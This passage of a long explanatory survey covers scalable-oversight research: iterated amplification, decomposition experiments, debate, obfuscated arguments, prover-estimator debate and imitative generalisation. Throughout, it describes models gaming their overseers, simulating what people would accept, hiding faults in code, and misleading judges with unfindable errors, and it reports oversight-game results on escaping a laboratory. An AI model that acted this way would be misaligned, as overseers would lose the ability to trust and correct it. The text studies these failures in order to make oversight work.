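2. If Xₙ is honest, then Amplify(H, Xₙ) is honest.
3. If Amplify(H, Xₙ) is honest, then Xₙ₊₁ is honest.

It follows that every model in the series is honest, however capable the later ones become.

A model with random parameters has no information to withhold, so the first premise depends mainly on whether H answers small questions truthfully and admits when they can't answer. The premise is harder to meet if the developers start from a pretrained language model, which has already learned a great deal from text. Training that model on H's answers to easy questions would not show whether it had become a direct translator or a human simulator.

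The second premise requires H to find sub-questions whose honest answers settle the original one, and to combine the answers without being misled. This can fail even when every helper is honest. One copy might come across a wrong but compelling argument, and the person reading its answer might accept the argument and pass it on. In a tree of a billion exchanges, even a rare argument of this kind would turn up many times, and those that reached the top would be the ones people found hardest to resist. How serious this is depends on how people behave in very large trees, which nobody can test directly because it would take too many people.

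The third premise requires X to learn from a limited sample how the amplified overseer would answer all other questions. Small failures could add up. If each round independently had a 99.9% chance of preserving honesty, honesty would have about a 90% chance of surviving 100 rounds and about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000.

That calculation assumes that later rounds never correct earlier errors. They might, because H can put the same sub-question to several copies of the model and take the majority answer. If each copy is right 80% of the time, the majority of five is right about 94% of the time. But this again assumes independent errors, and copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

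At least one reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a 2017 post by Christiano, worried more about distillation than about any other part of the scheme. The reply pointed to work on worst-case performance, including adversarial training (searching for inputs on which a model misbehaves and training on them), formal verification and tools for seeing inside a model. The reader doubted that a system restricted in these ways would be competitive. They gave OpenAI a 5% chance of building a safe general system this way in at most twice the time an unrestricted one would take, and a 60% chance of doing so in at most a hundred times as long. In 2017 Christiano had given perhaps a 50% chance that the basic strategy would eventually produce safe, state-of-the-art agents. The two were estimating different things, because the reader had assumed a narrower version of distillation, and their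 estimates rest more on judgment than on evidence.

The word "honest" in all three premises raises a further problem. A weak model may answer honestly only because it can't do anything else, for instance because it handles only questions on which the translator and the simulator agree. Such a model might stop answering honestly if it became more capable. For the induction to work, each model must be honest in a stronger sense. It must report what its information supports, and it must help H judge the next model in a way that makes the next model honest in this sense too. The induction is valid under this definition, but developers could not establish that a weak model meets it by checking the model's answers.

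### Why gaming is not supposed to pay

There are two ways in which amplification is meant to remove the incentive for gaming.

The first is to train by imitation. The loss in the pseudocode depends on how far X's output is from A, the answer that H gave with help. An answer that H would have found more convincing than A still gets a higher loss than A would, because it differs from A. X therefore gains nothing by finding weaknesses in H's judgment. This removes one incentive for gaming, but doesn't guarantee that X won't game for some other reason.

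Imitation can also fail in practice because the learner may not be able to do what the expert does. Suppose an expert stacks blocks quickly and knocks the tower over 1% of the time. A clumsier learner working at that speed would always knock it over. The learner should work slowly, but the expert never demonstrates this. Similarly, a model that can't do the reasoning behind H's answers might learn only to sound like H.

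Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei used imitation in their experiments but suspected that in many important applications, developers would instead learn a reward function from Amplify(H, X) and train X to maximise that reward. X would then again get more reward by exploiting any mistake in the overseer's judgment, so the method's success would depend on the overseer's strength.

Amplification is also meant to help in a second way, by always keeping the overseer more capable than the model it is training. H with several copies of Xₙ should do better than Xₙ alone, and Xₙ₊₁, which learns from the combination, should end up in between.

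An overseer that is more capable than the model overall may still be unable to judge its work. Suppose someone asks a model for an original picture, and the model copies an existing one with a few changes. The model needed to see only one picture to do this, but a judge who doesn't know which picture it used would have to compare the result with every picture in existence. A cleverer judge would have much the same problem, because it still wouldn't know which picture was copied. The overseer therefore has to be able to find out every relevant thing that the model knows.

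Imitation needs the same condition, because distillation deliberately trains X to predict what a person with help would say. X's prediction is honest as long as that help brings out everything that X's own information supports. In the SmartVault, H could ask copies of X what the thief was carrying on the way out and whether anything had touched the camera. If the sub-answers reveal the swap, H labels the scene "the diamond is gone", and a simulator of an unaided viewer gets a higher loss for saying that the diamond is still there. A simulator of the aided viewer predicts the label correctly, so it does as well in training as the direct translator, but it would fail on any theft that H and the copies missed.

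### AlphaGo Zero and the missing winner

Christiano pointed out in a 2017 post that a similar loop had already worked in AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Given a board position, the program learns a function p that predicts which move it will eventually choose and a function v that predicts who will win. To choose a move, it runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, using p and v to decide which continuations to explore. The developers then train p to predict the chosen move directly. A better p makes the next search stronger, which gives p a better target.

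In this comparison, the search is the amplification step, and training p to predict the search's choices is the distillation step. The general method is called *expert iteration*, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei describe their own method as very similar to it.

The main difference is that a game of Go has a winner. Even if both sides play at random, the rules determine who won, and that result keeps v from drifting away from actual outcomes. Iterated amplification has no such external objective. How H splits questions and combines the sub-answers implicitly defines what counts as a good answer. OpenAI describes amplification as building a training signal from scratch, whereas expert iteration reinforces one that already exists.

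A reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* also raised this difference. According to the reply, AlphaGo Zero is indeed better grounded and more likely to be stable, and this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Another reader pointed out that amplification does have some contact with reality, since H has to answer without help at the bottom of the tree.

Amplification's lack of an external objective is also the reason to use it. Tree search finds ways to get a high score, whatever the score measures, which made the search in the SmartVault dangerous.

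### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested whether training without an external objective could be stable and efficient. They chose five computer science problems with known solutions and withheld the solutions from the model. In each problem, X receives a large set of facts, such as the 128 connections in a network of 64 points, and answers questions about them. A short program takes the place of H. It never has access to the full set, but it can query individual facts, such as whether two points are connected, and it always receives correct answers to these *primitive questions*.

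| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k repetitions of the same shuffle? | Ask where half the repetitions take it, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by earlier variables? | Look up the definition and ask for the two earlier values | 6,000 |
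| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all the six-digit binary strings that match a pattern? | Fill in the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point to another? | Ask for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a point? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then for that point's label | 20,000 |

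For example, to find where item x ends up after 13 shuffles, the program queries X for the position of x after six. It then queries X for where an item at that position would be after six more, and looks up the effect of the last shuffle without using X. X learned to answer six-shuffle questions earlier in training, when the program split each one into two three-shuffle questions.

Some of the programs also check X's answers. In the shortest-path task, the program queries X for the first point on the path and then checks that a connection leads to it. If there is none, the program returns a question mark instead of a number. A human overseer would need to do something similar with sub-answers that don't fit together.

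Asking a real person to split every training question would be too expensive, so the researchers trained a second model, H′, to imitate H. It learns only how to choose sub-questions and combine sub-answers, which takes far less data than learning the whole task. Four processes ran in parallel:

- The program answered sampled questions with X's help, and the researchers recorded each of its decisions.
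- H′ learned to predict these decisions.
- H′ took the program's place and, with X's help, produced a large number of question-and-answer pairs.
- X learned from these pairs.

H′ had to keep learning throughout, because X's sub-answers changed as X improved.

The researchers started with instances of size 8 for each problem and increased the size towards 64 whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. They compared the results with those of ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains directly on correct answers. The supervised model also started with small instances.

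Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, and at worst it needed modestly more training steps than supervised learning. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, since running H′ with copies of X took between 3 and 10 calls to each for every answer. The method still seems competitive despite these increases. The aim was only to match supervised learning using less information.

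The larger difference was in how much an expert would have had to supply. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions. H′ and X together generated the rest of the data. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more calls, because imitating a real person might take a high-quality language model. But they thought that learning to split questions would often still require much less expert input than learning to answer them directly.

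The training curves for the shuffling task show X learning easier problems before harder ones, as expected. The program needs no help with two or three shuffles, so the amplified system soon gets all of these right. X learns these answers, then the ones for four to seven shuffles, and so on up to the range from 32 to 63. X is always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it imitates. The amplified system is also slightly less accurate on each harder group than X is on the group below, because it needs several correct sub-answers at once. These drops in accuracy stayed small enough for X to learn the hardest group, which is some evidence against the worry about accumulating errors, at least for a few levels of clean problems.

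### What a program in place of a person leaves untested

The program split every question correctly, so the experiments could not show whether people can split interesting real questions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei acknowledge this, and OpenAI said at the time that it planned to use real people later. The three argue that people could split such questions well enough, because splitting need only help a little. If ten copies of the model working together did only 10% better than one copy, their answers would still be worth learning from. They add that the copies can also work one after another, and that human organisations often outperform individuals despite politics and conflicting interests, which the copies do not have.

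Some researchers prefer not to rely on decomposition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) presents a method for tasks that are not easy to decompose. It divides supervision by expertise and trains on labels that identify only which answers are wrong. Later experiments tried decomposition with people and with language models, and found errors that are hard to trace to any one step.

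The 2018 experiments also provide very little evidence about honesty. The program acting as overseer made no mistakes and could look up any fact it needed, so a model that simulated it would have been perfectly honest. X also brought no knowledge of its own, since it started from random parameters and was given all the facts it needed. In the SmartVault, by contrast, nobody can look up the answer to "is the diamond still there?", and the predictor has learned things about the world that its overseers have not.

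### Knowledge that splitting a question may not reach

In their 2021 report on the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that amplification works as well as it could. In this scenario, AI assistants honestly help people with research and explain what they find, as far as their abilities and the available time allow. People then use what they have learned to label scenes they had found too difficult.

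The report describes how training could fail even in this optimistic case. The predictor learned about the world through gradient descent on a large dataset, which keeps any change that improves the predictions, whether or not anybody could understand it. People with AI assistants learn from arguments and experiments that they can follow. There is no particular reason to expect the second process to reach the same knowledge as efficiently. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second could well take far more resources to train. By that point, the most efficient way to make progress in biology might be to train large networks that predict well but that nobody understands.

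In the vault, the predictor might have learned a fact about transistors that lets a thief corrupt the system's memory under conditions that look harmless. If people and their assistants could not discover this fact within the budget, none of their labels would reflect it. A reporter that simulates the assisted people would appear to answer every training question correctly, but would still say that the diamond was safe if a thief used this attack.

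Splitting the question more finely may not help. Suppose a model has learned from a billion card payments to recognise fraud, and H asks whether one payment is fraudulent. H can ask whether the amount is unusual or whether the card has suddenly turned up in another country, because people know these things matter. But the model may be relying on a faint pattern across millions of records that has no name and doesn't show in any single record, so H would not know to ask about it. H could ask a copy of X what makes the payment look suspicious, but X learned to answer such questions from earlier labels, which contained only reasons people had already thought of.

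H could instead split up the dataset, giving each copy a few records to examine. The copies would then need to know what to look for, and H would have to go through all the records again for every possible regularity. HCH could do this because it has no limit on its size, but it would take too much computation for a competitive system. Gradient descent routinely picks up such regularities, and imitative generalisation is an attempt to use its efficiency to search for them in a form that H can apply.

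## Tests of question decomposition and its known failures

The 2018 experiments left open whether people can split real questions well enough for iterated amplification to work. This depends on the *factored cognition* hypothesis, which holds that people can break tasks down into small, mostly independent subtasks. Ought, a research non-profit, tried this with people who each worked on a small piece of a problem and knew little about the rest. Later tests have mostly used language models. Nearly all of them measure whether splitting questions makes a system more capable, and few provide evidence on whether its answers are honest.

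### Summarising whole books

Ought's work did not settle how many natural tasks people can decompose this way. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) cited it in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* and still called the question open. Their project at OpenAI tackled summarising novels, a task that is slow for anyone to check. The books they trained on averaged more than 100,000 words, while their GPT-3 models could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time.

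A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each one. The algorithm then joined about a dozen summaries at a time for the model to summarise, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. To train the model, people wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries. At the upper levels they read the model's earlier summaries instead of the book, so the model's own work helped them supervise it. If they had read every book in full, each label would have cost more than 50 times as much.

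For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, none of which the model had seen. Two people read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5. The model's average rating was well below that of the human summaries, and many of its summaries read like lists of events.

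Ratings for whole books were also lower than for any of the separate summarising tasks, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next. Training on the upper levels should have helped, but models trained only on the first branch of the tree did about as well as models trained on all of it. The last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Distribution shift may be the reason, since each round of training changes the lower-level summaries, leaving the upper levels with text unlike what they trained on. The lack of benefit from training on the upper levels is discouraging for amplification, which depends on those levels learning something.

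One mistake shows how an error can get past careful graders. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Graders judged each summary only against the text the model had received for it, so anyone grading the next level up would have read about a proposal and had no reason to object to a summary that included one. Wu and colleagues count it among the advantages of decomposition that a claim can be traced back down the tree to the original passage, but someone would have needed a reason to check this one.

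Other information never reaches the final summary. A novelist may build up love or resentment through dozens of small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they are what the book is about. The faint pattern across millions of card payments is also made up of details that seem minor individually. Wu and colleagues thought that letting the model learn how to split a book might help with some of these problems, but probably not all.

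In their book project, Wu and colleagues left out the part of the amplification loop that would train a model to go straight from a book to its summary, partly because such a model would have needed to take in far more text at once.

### Whether answers depend on the sub-answers

People who read a model's sub-answers usually want to know why it gave its final answer. Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Stated reasoning can be unfaithful even when it looks sensible, because a model can write out steps and then give an answer that doesn't depend on them.

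*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of getting a model to reason on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model was built on the same base as Claude 1.3. In ordinary *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step before answering. In a variant, it writes sub-questions and answers them one after another in the same text. In *factored decomposition*, it writes the sub-questions, and fresh copies of the model answer them without seeing the original question. The model then uses the sub-answers to give a final answer.

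In one test of faithfulness, researchers had the model insert a mistake into one step of its reasoning, regenerate the later steps, and answer again. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on that reasoning. In another test, the user said they thought a wrong answer was correct.

| Method | Correct answers | Answers that changed after a planted mistake | Drop in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer |
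|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only, no reasoning | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions answered in the same text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition lowered accuracy by about four points compared with chain of thought, but it made the answers depend much more on the stated steps and more than halved the effect of the user's suggestion. The variant that used sub-questions but kept everything in one text was the most easily swayed of all, so sub-questions alone did not produce this reduction. Factored decomposition probably reduces the effect because a fresh copy of the model, asked when a band formed, is not shown the user's belief about the date, so that belief can't influence its answer.

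This is some of the best evidence that decomposition helps with honesty, but it covers only part of the problem. Hiding a user's opinion stops a model from repeating it, but a human simulator predicts what people would generally believe, and it can do that from the sub-question alone. The results for TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions fit this worry. Factored decomposition got 75.3% of them right, compared with 74.7% for worked examples without reasoning, a difference of about two questions out of 300. On questions that require combining several facts, factored decomposition got 83.0% right and worked examples got 77.0%.

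Radhakrishnan and colleagues also point out that they had no access to the model's actual reasoning and had to infer faithfulness from its behaviour. A faithful answer can still rest on false sub-answers. If every copy in the SmartVault example wrongly answers that nobody touched the camera, a final answer that depends entirely on those replies will be wrong.

### Models that call themselves

Since 2025, researchers have used decomposition mainly to make language models more capable. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that keeps a long document outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to inspect parts of the document, split it up, and call a language model on the pieces. Those calls can make further calls.

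The gains were large on tasks that need almost every part of a text. One such task required comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself and 43.9 when it could write code but not make calls. It scored 58.0 with one level of calls and 76.0 with three. The calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini or, with more than one level, to further systems of the same kind.

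Adding levels didn't always help. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48.0 on a related task with one level and 26.0 with two. It often made syntax errors in its code, and with two levels it also wrote code inside the calls, where it could make more of them.

How the problem was split also mattered. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% by itself, 50.6% when it chose how to split them, and 65.6% when it was given hints about how to split them. In mathematics, it scored 26.0% by itself, 5.6% with its own splits, and 32.0% with the hints. These results are some evidence for having people guide the splitting, at least for problems whose structure they understand.

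Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,000 recorded runs of a larger one, and the small model's scores rose by a median of 28% on four unrelated tasks. It mainly learned how to inspect a text and launch calls. Similarly, in the 2018 experiments, a second model learned to imitate the program that split the questions.

All these tasks had known answers, and the system had access to all the text it needed. When GPT-5 scored 0.1, it evidently couldn't work out the list of pairs in one pass, so it wasn't withholding the list. The improvement therefore reflects capability and provides almost no evidence about honesty.

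*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn to call themselves on sub-questions as part of the text they generate. When the model writes a sub-question between two reserved markers, a new workspace opens that contains only that sub-question. When it writes an answer between another pair of markers, the workspace closes and only the answer goes to the level above. This is close to HCH, in which a human consults copies of himself. The full text still contains every workspace, so a person could go back and read the work that the level above did not receive.

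### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, every step has to be right, and the model gets each one wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing without a mistake is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

Now let three copies of the model do each step and take the majority answer. A step goes wrong only if at least two copies make the same mistake. Counting every pair of errors as such a failure, the chance per step is at most

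3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

and the chance of completing all 1,000 steps is about 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰, or 74%. With five copies per step it is about 99%. Decomposition makes this cheap, because small steps have answers that are easy to compare. Copies that each wrote out the whole solution would rarely produce two that matched, even if most of their steps were right.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models tested earlier that year had mostly failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

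Each call to the model covered a single move. It received the position of the disks, the previous move and a general strategy, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the chance of getting through s steps is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

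For a model that errs once in 1,000 moves, requiring a two-vote lead gives about a 35% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle, and requiring a three-vote lead gives a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues required a three-vote lead and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The model solved the puzzle without error.

This is impressive as a test of execution, and it shows that a low but steady error rate need not ruin a very long process. But the researchers supplied the strategy, so the test did not cover finding a way to split the problem. Anyone can also check a move by looking at the disks. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also let the system propose splits and vote on them, with promising results on multiplying long numbers.

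### Errors that every copy makes

Voting helps only if the right answer is the model's most likely answer. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 65% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 copies is wrong about 98% of the time.

Even a few shared errors matter in a long task. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate, if every copy fails together in a tenth of these errors, each step has a 0.1% chance of a shared error. The chance of avoiding them all is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and voting cannot raise the chance of success above that. With three copies, the chance of success falls from 74% to about 29%. If all the errors are shared, voting does not raise it above the original 0.004%.

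Meyerson and colleagues found signs of this problem even in a puzzle where all the steps are alike. In a sample of 10,000 moves, two separate runs never failed on the same move. In the full puzzle, however, when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict. Rejecting such answers removed some of these cases, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting. For tasks where rejecting these answers is not enough, the researchers suggest rewording the question or using different models, so that the copies are less likely to fail together.

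Human simulators would be a severe case of shared error. If a perfect fake replaced the diamond on the pedestal, every copy would answer that the diamond is still there, and H would have no sign that anything was wrong. Different models might disagree more often, but if they learned from the same human labels, they may all have learned the same policy.

### Chains of overseers

The induction in iterated amplification is also a long chain. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify such a chain in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. In the process they call *nested oversight*, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

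They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. In one, the opponent hides a fault in a computer program and the overseer inspects the code. In another, the overseer judges a debate. The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

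p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

They also estimated how quickly skill at each game rises with general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage.

One of their example settings shows why adding stages can make oversight less likely to succeed. The final system is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability. An overseer has a 200-point advantage in the game against an equally able opponent, so in a direct contest the first overseer would be 300 points behind and would win about 15% of the time. With one intermediate model, each overseer is only 50 points behind and wins about 43% of the time, but the chance of winning both contests is about 18%. With two intermediate models, the overseer is a slight favourite at every stage, but the chance of winning all three contests is only about 16%.

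Engels and colleagues used the games' measured ratings and the best number of stages to estimate the chance of success for a gap of 400 points in general ability. The chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden faults in code, and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a laboratory. Debate did best because stronger judges performed better, while stronger debaters were not much better at misleading them. Its result still falls far short of the safety standards they mention, such as fewer than one fatal aircraft accident in 100,000 hours of flight.

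The calculation shows that a small advantage for the overseer at every stage is not enough. However, the percentages do not estimate how likely amplification is to work. The overseer in these games acts alone, while H can consult several copies of the current model. The opponents were also instructed to win, whereas a model trained by imitation has that goal only if training happens to produce it.

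### Arguments with a fault nobody can find

Someone who looked at the right step could recognise the errors described so far. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more troublesome failure, which they had found while testing debate, a method in which two AI systems defend different answers to a question and a person judges between them. The debaters can split a claim into smaller ones, and the judge follows only one line of the argument down to a claim simple enough to check. The hope was that a debater who knew a claim was false could always lead the judge to the fault.

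Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Dishonest debaters could often win by splitting a false claim so that their opponent could not tell which part was false, then splitting the parts in the same way, and so on. The result was a long argument in which nearly every step was correct but the conclusion was wrong. Both debaters knew that it had to contain a mistake, but neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano called this an *obfuscated argument*.

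A simplified example uses RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. Mathematicians can prove that it has smaller factors, but nobody has publicly found them. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it has none, picks a number X of a suitable size, and argues as follows:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor at or above X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

At least one of the first two claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range.

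A judge might learn to distrust this trick, but the physics arguments were harder to dismiss because they looked so much like honest ones. A correct argument can also be long and depend on every step. The dishonest debater can then claim that it must contain a mistake somewhere, just as the honest debater does with the false argument. In both cases the judge sees one side trusting a complicated argument and the other doubting it without being able to point to a flaw.

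Spot checks don't help much. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking 100 at random misses it 90% of the time. The honest debater may have a good reason for suspicion, such as having seen this approach tend to go wrong on many similar problems, but may be unable to justify it to the judge.

In theory, debate had seemed able to do more, but the theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw in an argument. Debaters with realistic limits can support only arguments they could have written out in full for someone to check, or arguments that stay correct unless many of their steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought many important decisions had no justification of either kind.

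Amplification has the same problem, even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose H splits the question "Is the diamond safe?" into 1,000 questions about individual sensors and moments. The thief interfered with one sensor for one second, which is extremely hard to detect from the readings at that point alone. The copy that receives this question honestly answers that there was probably no interference. The other 999 copies give the same answer, so H concludes that the diamond is safe. The model might have reached the right answer by considering the readings together, but H split the question in a way that gave one copy a part it could not work out.

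H can't tell from the top of the tree whether a set of sub-questions will lead to the right answer. A good set may look just like a bad one, and telling them apart may require going through the whole tree. This breaks the second premise of the induction, that honest copies make an honest overseer.

H can get some warning by asking the copies for probabilities. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 answers all being right, it is in doubt even when each answer is 99.9% likely to be right. But equally long honest arguments would come with similar probabilities, so H would also have to doubt a great many correct conclusions.

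It is harder to say how often this would happen in practice. Debate training rewards whatever wins, so it could push a model towards obfuscated arguments. Imitation-based amplification has no such reward, so a bad split would mostly be an accident. If developers trained the copies to produce splits that H found convincing, the same pressure would apply. The experiments used human debaters, so they show that people can construct these arguments, but not how readily a model would learn to.

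### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new form of debate in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. According to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the dishonest debater in such cases has an efficient strategy, while the honest opponent has to solve a much harder problem to win. The new protocol tries to make the two debaters' effort more equal.

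Prover-estimator debate gives the debaters different jobs. The *prover* splits a claim into smaller claims meant to support it. The *estimator* gives a probability for each smaller claim, but doesn't have to say which of them is false. The prover then has to say whether these estimates are too high or too low, and the debate continues in the same way on one of the smaller claims until it reaches something the judge can settle.

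In the RSA-2048 example, an estimator who doesn't know where the factors are could assign each half of the argument a probability of about 50%. A dishonest prover needs both halves to be true, so they have to show that these estimates are too low. They can't do this reliably without knowing something about where the factors lie, so the obfuscation that protected the false argument also keeps them from defending it.

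Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that an honest debater can win this game with roughly as much computation as their opponent if the honest argument is *stable*. Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change its conclusion. Suppose the claim is that most of 1,000 independent measurements show an intact diamond. If 900 do, a few doubtful readings make no difference, but if only 501 do, a single error could reverse the result.

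This assumption excludes many valid arguments. If a correct proof has 1,000 steps that must all hold, an estimator can assign each step a 99.9% probability and still make the conclusion look doubtful. An honest prover may not be able to remove enough of that doubt. The protocol therefore protects the judge from false claims partly by letting some true ones fail. How serious this limitation is depends on how many of the questions people care about have a stable argument for the right answer, which nobody has measured.

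The guarantee also requires the judge to be right about the simplest claims and training to produce debaters that play well. The mathematics shows that an efficient estimator exists for a given prover, but not that gradient descent would find one with reasonable resources. One reader who admired the formal work did not think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for decomposition in general.

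Also, the result applies to debate and not directly to amplification. H could use the same idea by accepting only conclusions that would still hold if several sub-answers were wrong, but would then have to leave more questions unanswered.

People have to be able to follow an argument, whether or not it is stable, and a model that relies on patterns in its data may be unable to produce one they can follow. Barnes and Christiano were considering imitative generalisation for knowledge that comes from such patterns.

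## How imitative generalisation learns what people would conclude from the data

Imitative generalisation is a way to find patterns that people might never think to ask about when splitting up a question. It searches for a *learned description*, z, of what the data show, in a form people can use. Christiano proposed the idea in 2020 under the name "learning the prior". Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explained a simpler version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), and considered it more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

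### What a network favours before it sees the data

Many different rules fit any finite set of examples, so every learning method has to favour some rules over others. Its prior expresses these preferences as probabilities. A neural network's prior is a side effect of how developers train it. Training may produce the network with the smallest parameters, or the one that gradient descent reaches most easily. Christiano objected that neither network learns a rule close to what a person would believe after studying the same examples.

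With enough data this would hardly matter. Christiano considered *universal* priors, which give some weight to every prediction method that a computer could run. A prior P is universal if, for any other computable prior Q, there is a positive constant c such that

P(x) > c · Q(x) for every possible sequence of data x.

P can therefore fall behind Q by at most a fixed factor, which enough data will make up for. But the factor can be enormous, so a real dataset may be too small to make up for it.

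Christiano expected a learner with a poor prior to work around it indirectly. He imagined a clumsy programming language in which every character must appear ten times in a row. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program that best predicts some data takes 1,000 characters in an ordinary language and therefore 10,000 in the clumsy one. An interpreter for the ordinary language might take 200 characters, or 2,000 in the clumsy language, and the original program can then follow unchanged, for a total of 3,000. A prior that generates programs by picking characters at random makes the shorter version vastly more probable.

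In a real learner, a system that reasons about the world and aims to predict well could end up acting as the interpreter. Christiano worried about how such a system would answer questions that nobody can check. It might give whatever answer people would accept, as the human simulator does, or it might have predicted well only to serve some other goal and stop when that no longer helped. He was unsure how serious this would be in practice, but he preferred to give the learner a prior so good that no system inside it could do better. His best guess was to learn that prior from people.

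### From forecasting by hand to a search

Suppose planners have a dataset D of past questions with known answers, and a set D′ of questions about the coming years. If both are small, they can hire someone to study D and answer every question in D′. If D′ is too large, they can pay people to answer a random sample of the questions and train a model on those answers.

Neither works if D contains billions of examples, because nobody can read it. But people could read a few pages of background material containing forecasting rules, assumptions and estimates of important quantities. The planners can therefore search for the pages that would have most helped people answer the past questions, while also weighing how plausible the pages are.

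Barnes's version needs two kinds of human judgment. The *human prior*, P_H(z), is how plausible people find a description before they see how well it fits the data. The *human likelihood*, P_H(y | x, z), is the probability that people give to answer y for case x if they take z to be true. The best description is

z* = the z that maximises log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z),

where the sum covers all the labelled cases (x, y) in D. The procedure then has four steps:

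1. Ask people how plausible various descriptions are, and how probable they would find various answers given these descriptions. Train one model to predict the first kind of judgment and another to predict the second.
2. Use these models to search for z*. As the search reaches new descriptions, ask people about those too and retrain the models.
3. Give z* to people and have them answer a random sample of the new cases in D′.
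4. Train a final model on their answers and use it for the rest of D′.

The search needs the models because it involves far too many judgments for people to make themselves. Scoring 1,000 descriptions on 200 cases takes 200,000 judgments. However, a person only ever needs to work out what z implies about a single case, or how believable z is.

Barnes thought it unreasonable to ask people for exact probabilities, and suggested showing them pairs of descriptions and asking which is more plausible. This is easier, but the objective needs more than a ranking because it weighs the prior against the likelihood. If people only say which description is more plausible, the model may not learn whether they mean ten times or a million times more plausible, and that difference determines how much data it takes to change their minds. Christiano suggested asking for the ratio between two priors, which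 would provide this information if people can estimate such ratios.

### Two rules for recognising a husky

In Barnes's example about dog breeds, every husky in the labelled photos happens to be standing on snow, but the new photos also show huskies on grass. The available labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and no guidebook exists.

A neural network could learn either of two rules from these photos:

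- **Snow rule:** if the lower half of the picture is mostly white, the dog is a husky.
- **Dog rule:** a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf.

The figures in this example are invented, because Barnes gives none. Let D contain 100 huskies on snow and 100 dogs of other breeds on grass. People using either rule give 95% probability to the correct label of every photo. Both rules therefore have the same log likelihood, 200 × ln 0.95 = −10.26, so the photos can't be used to choose between them.

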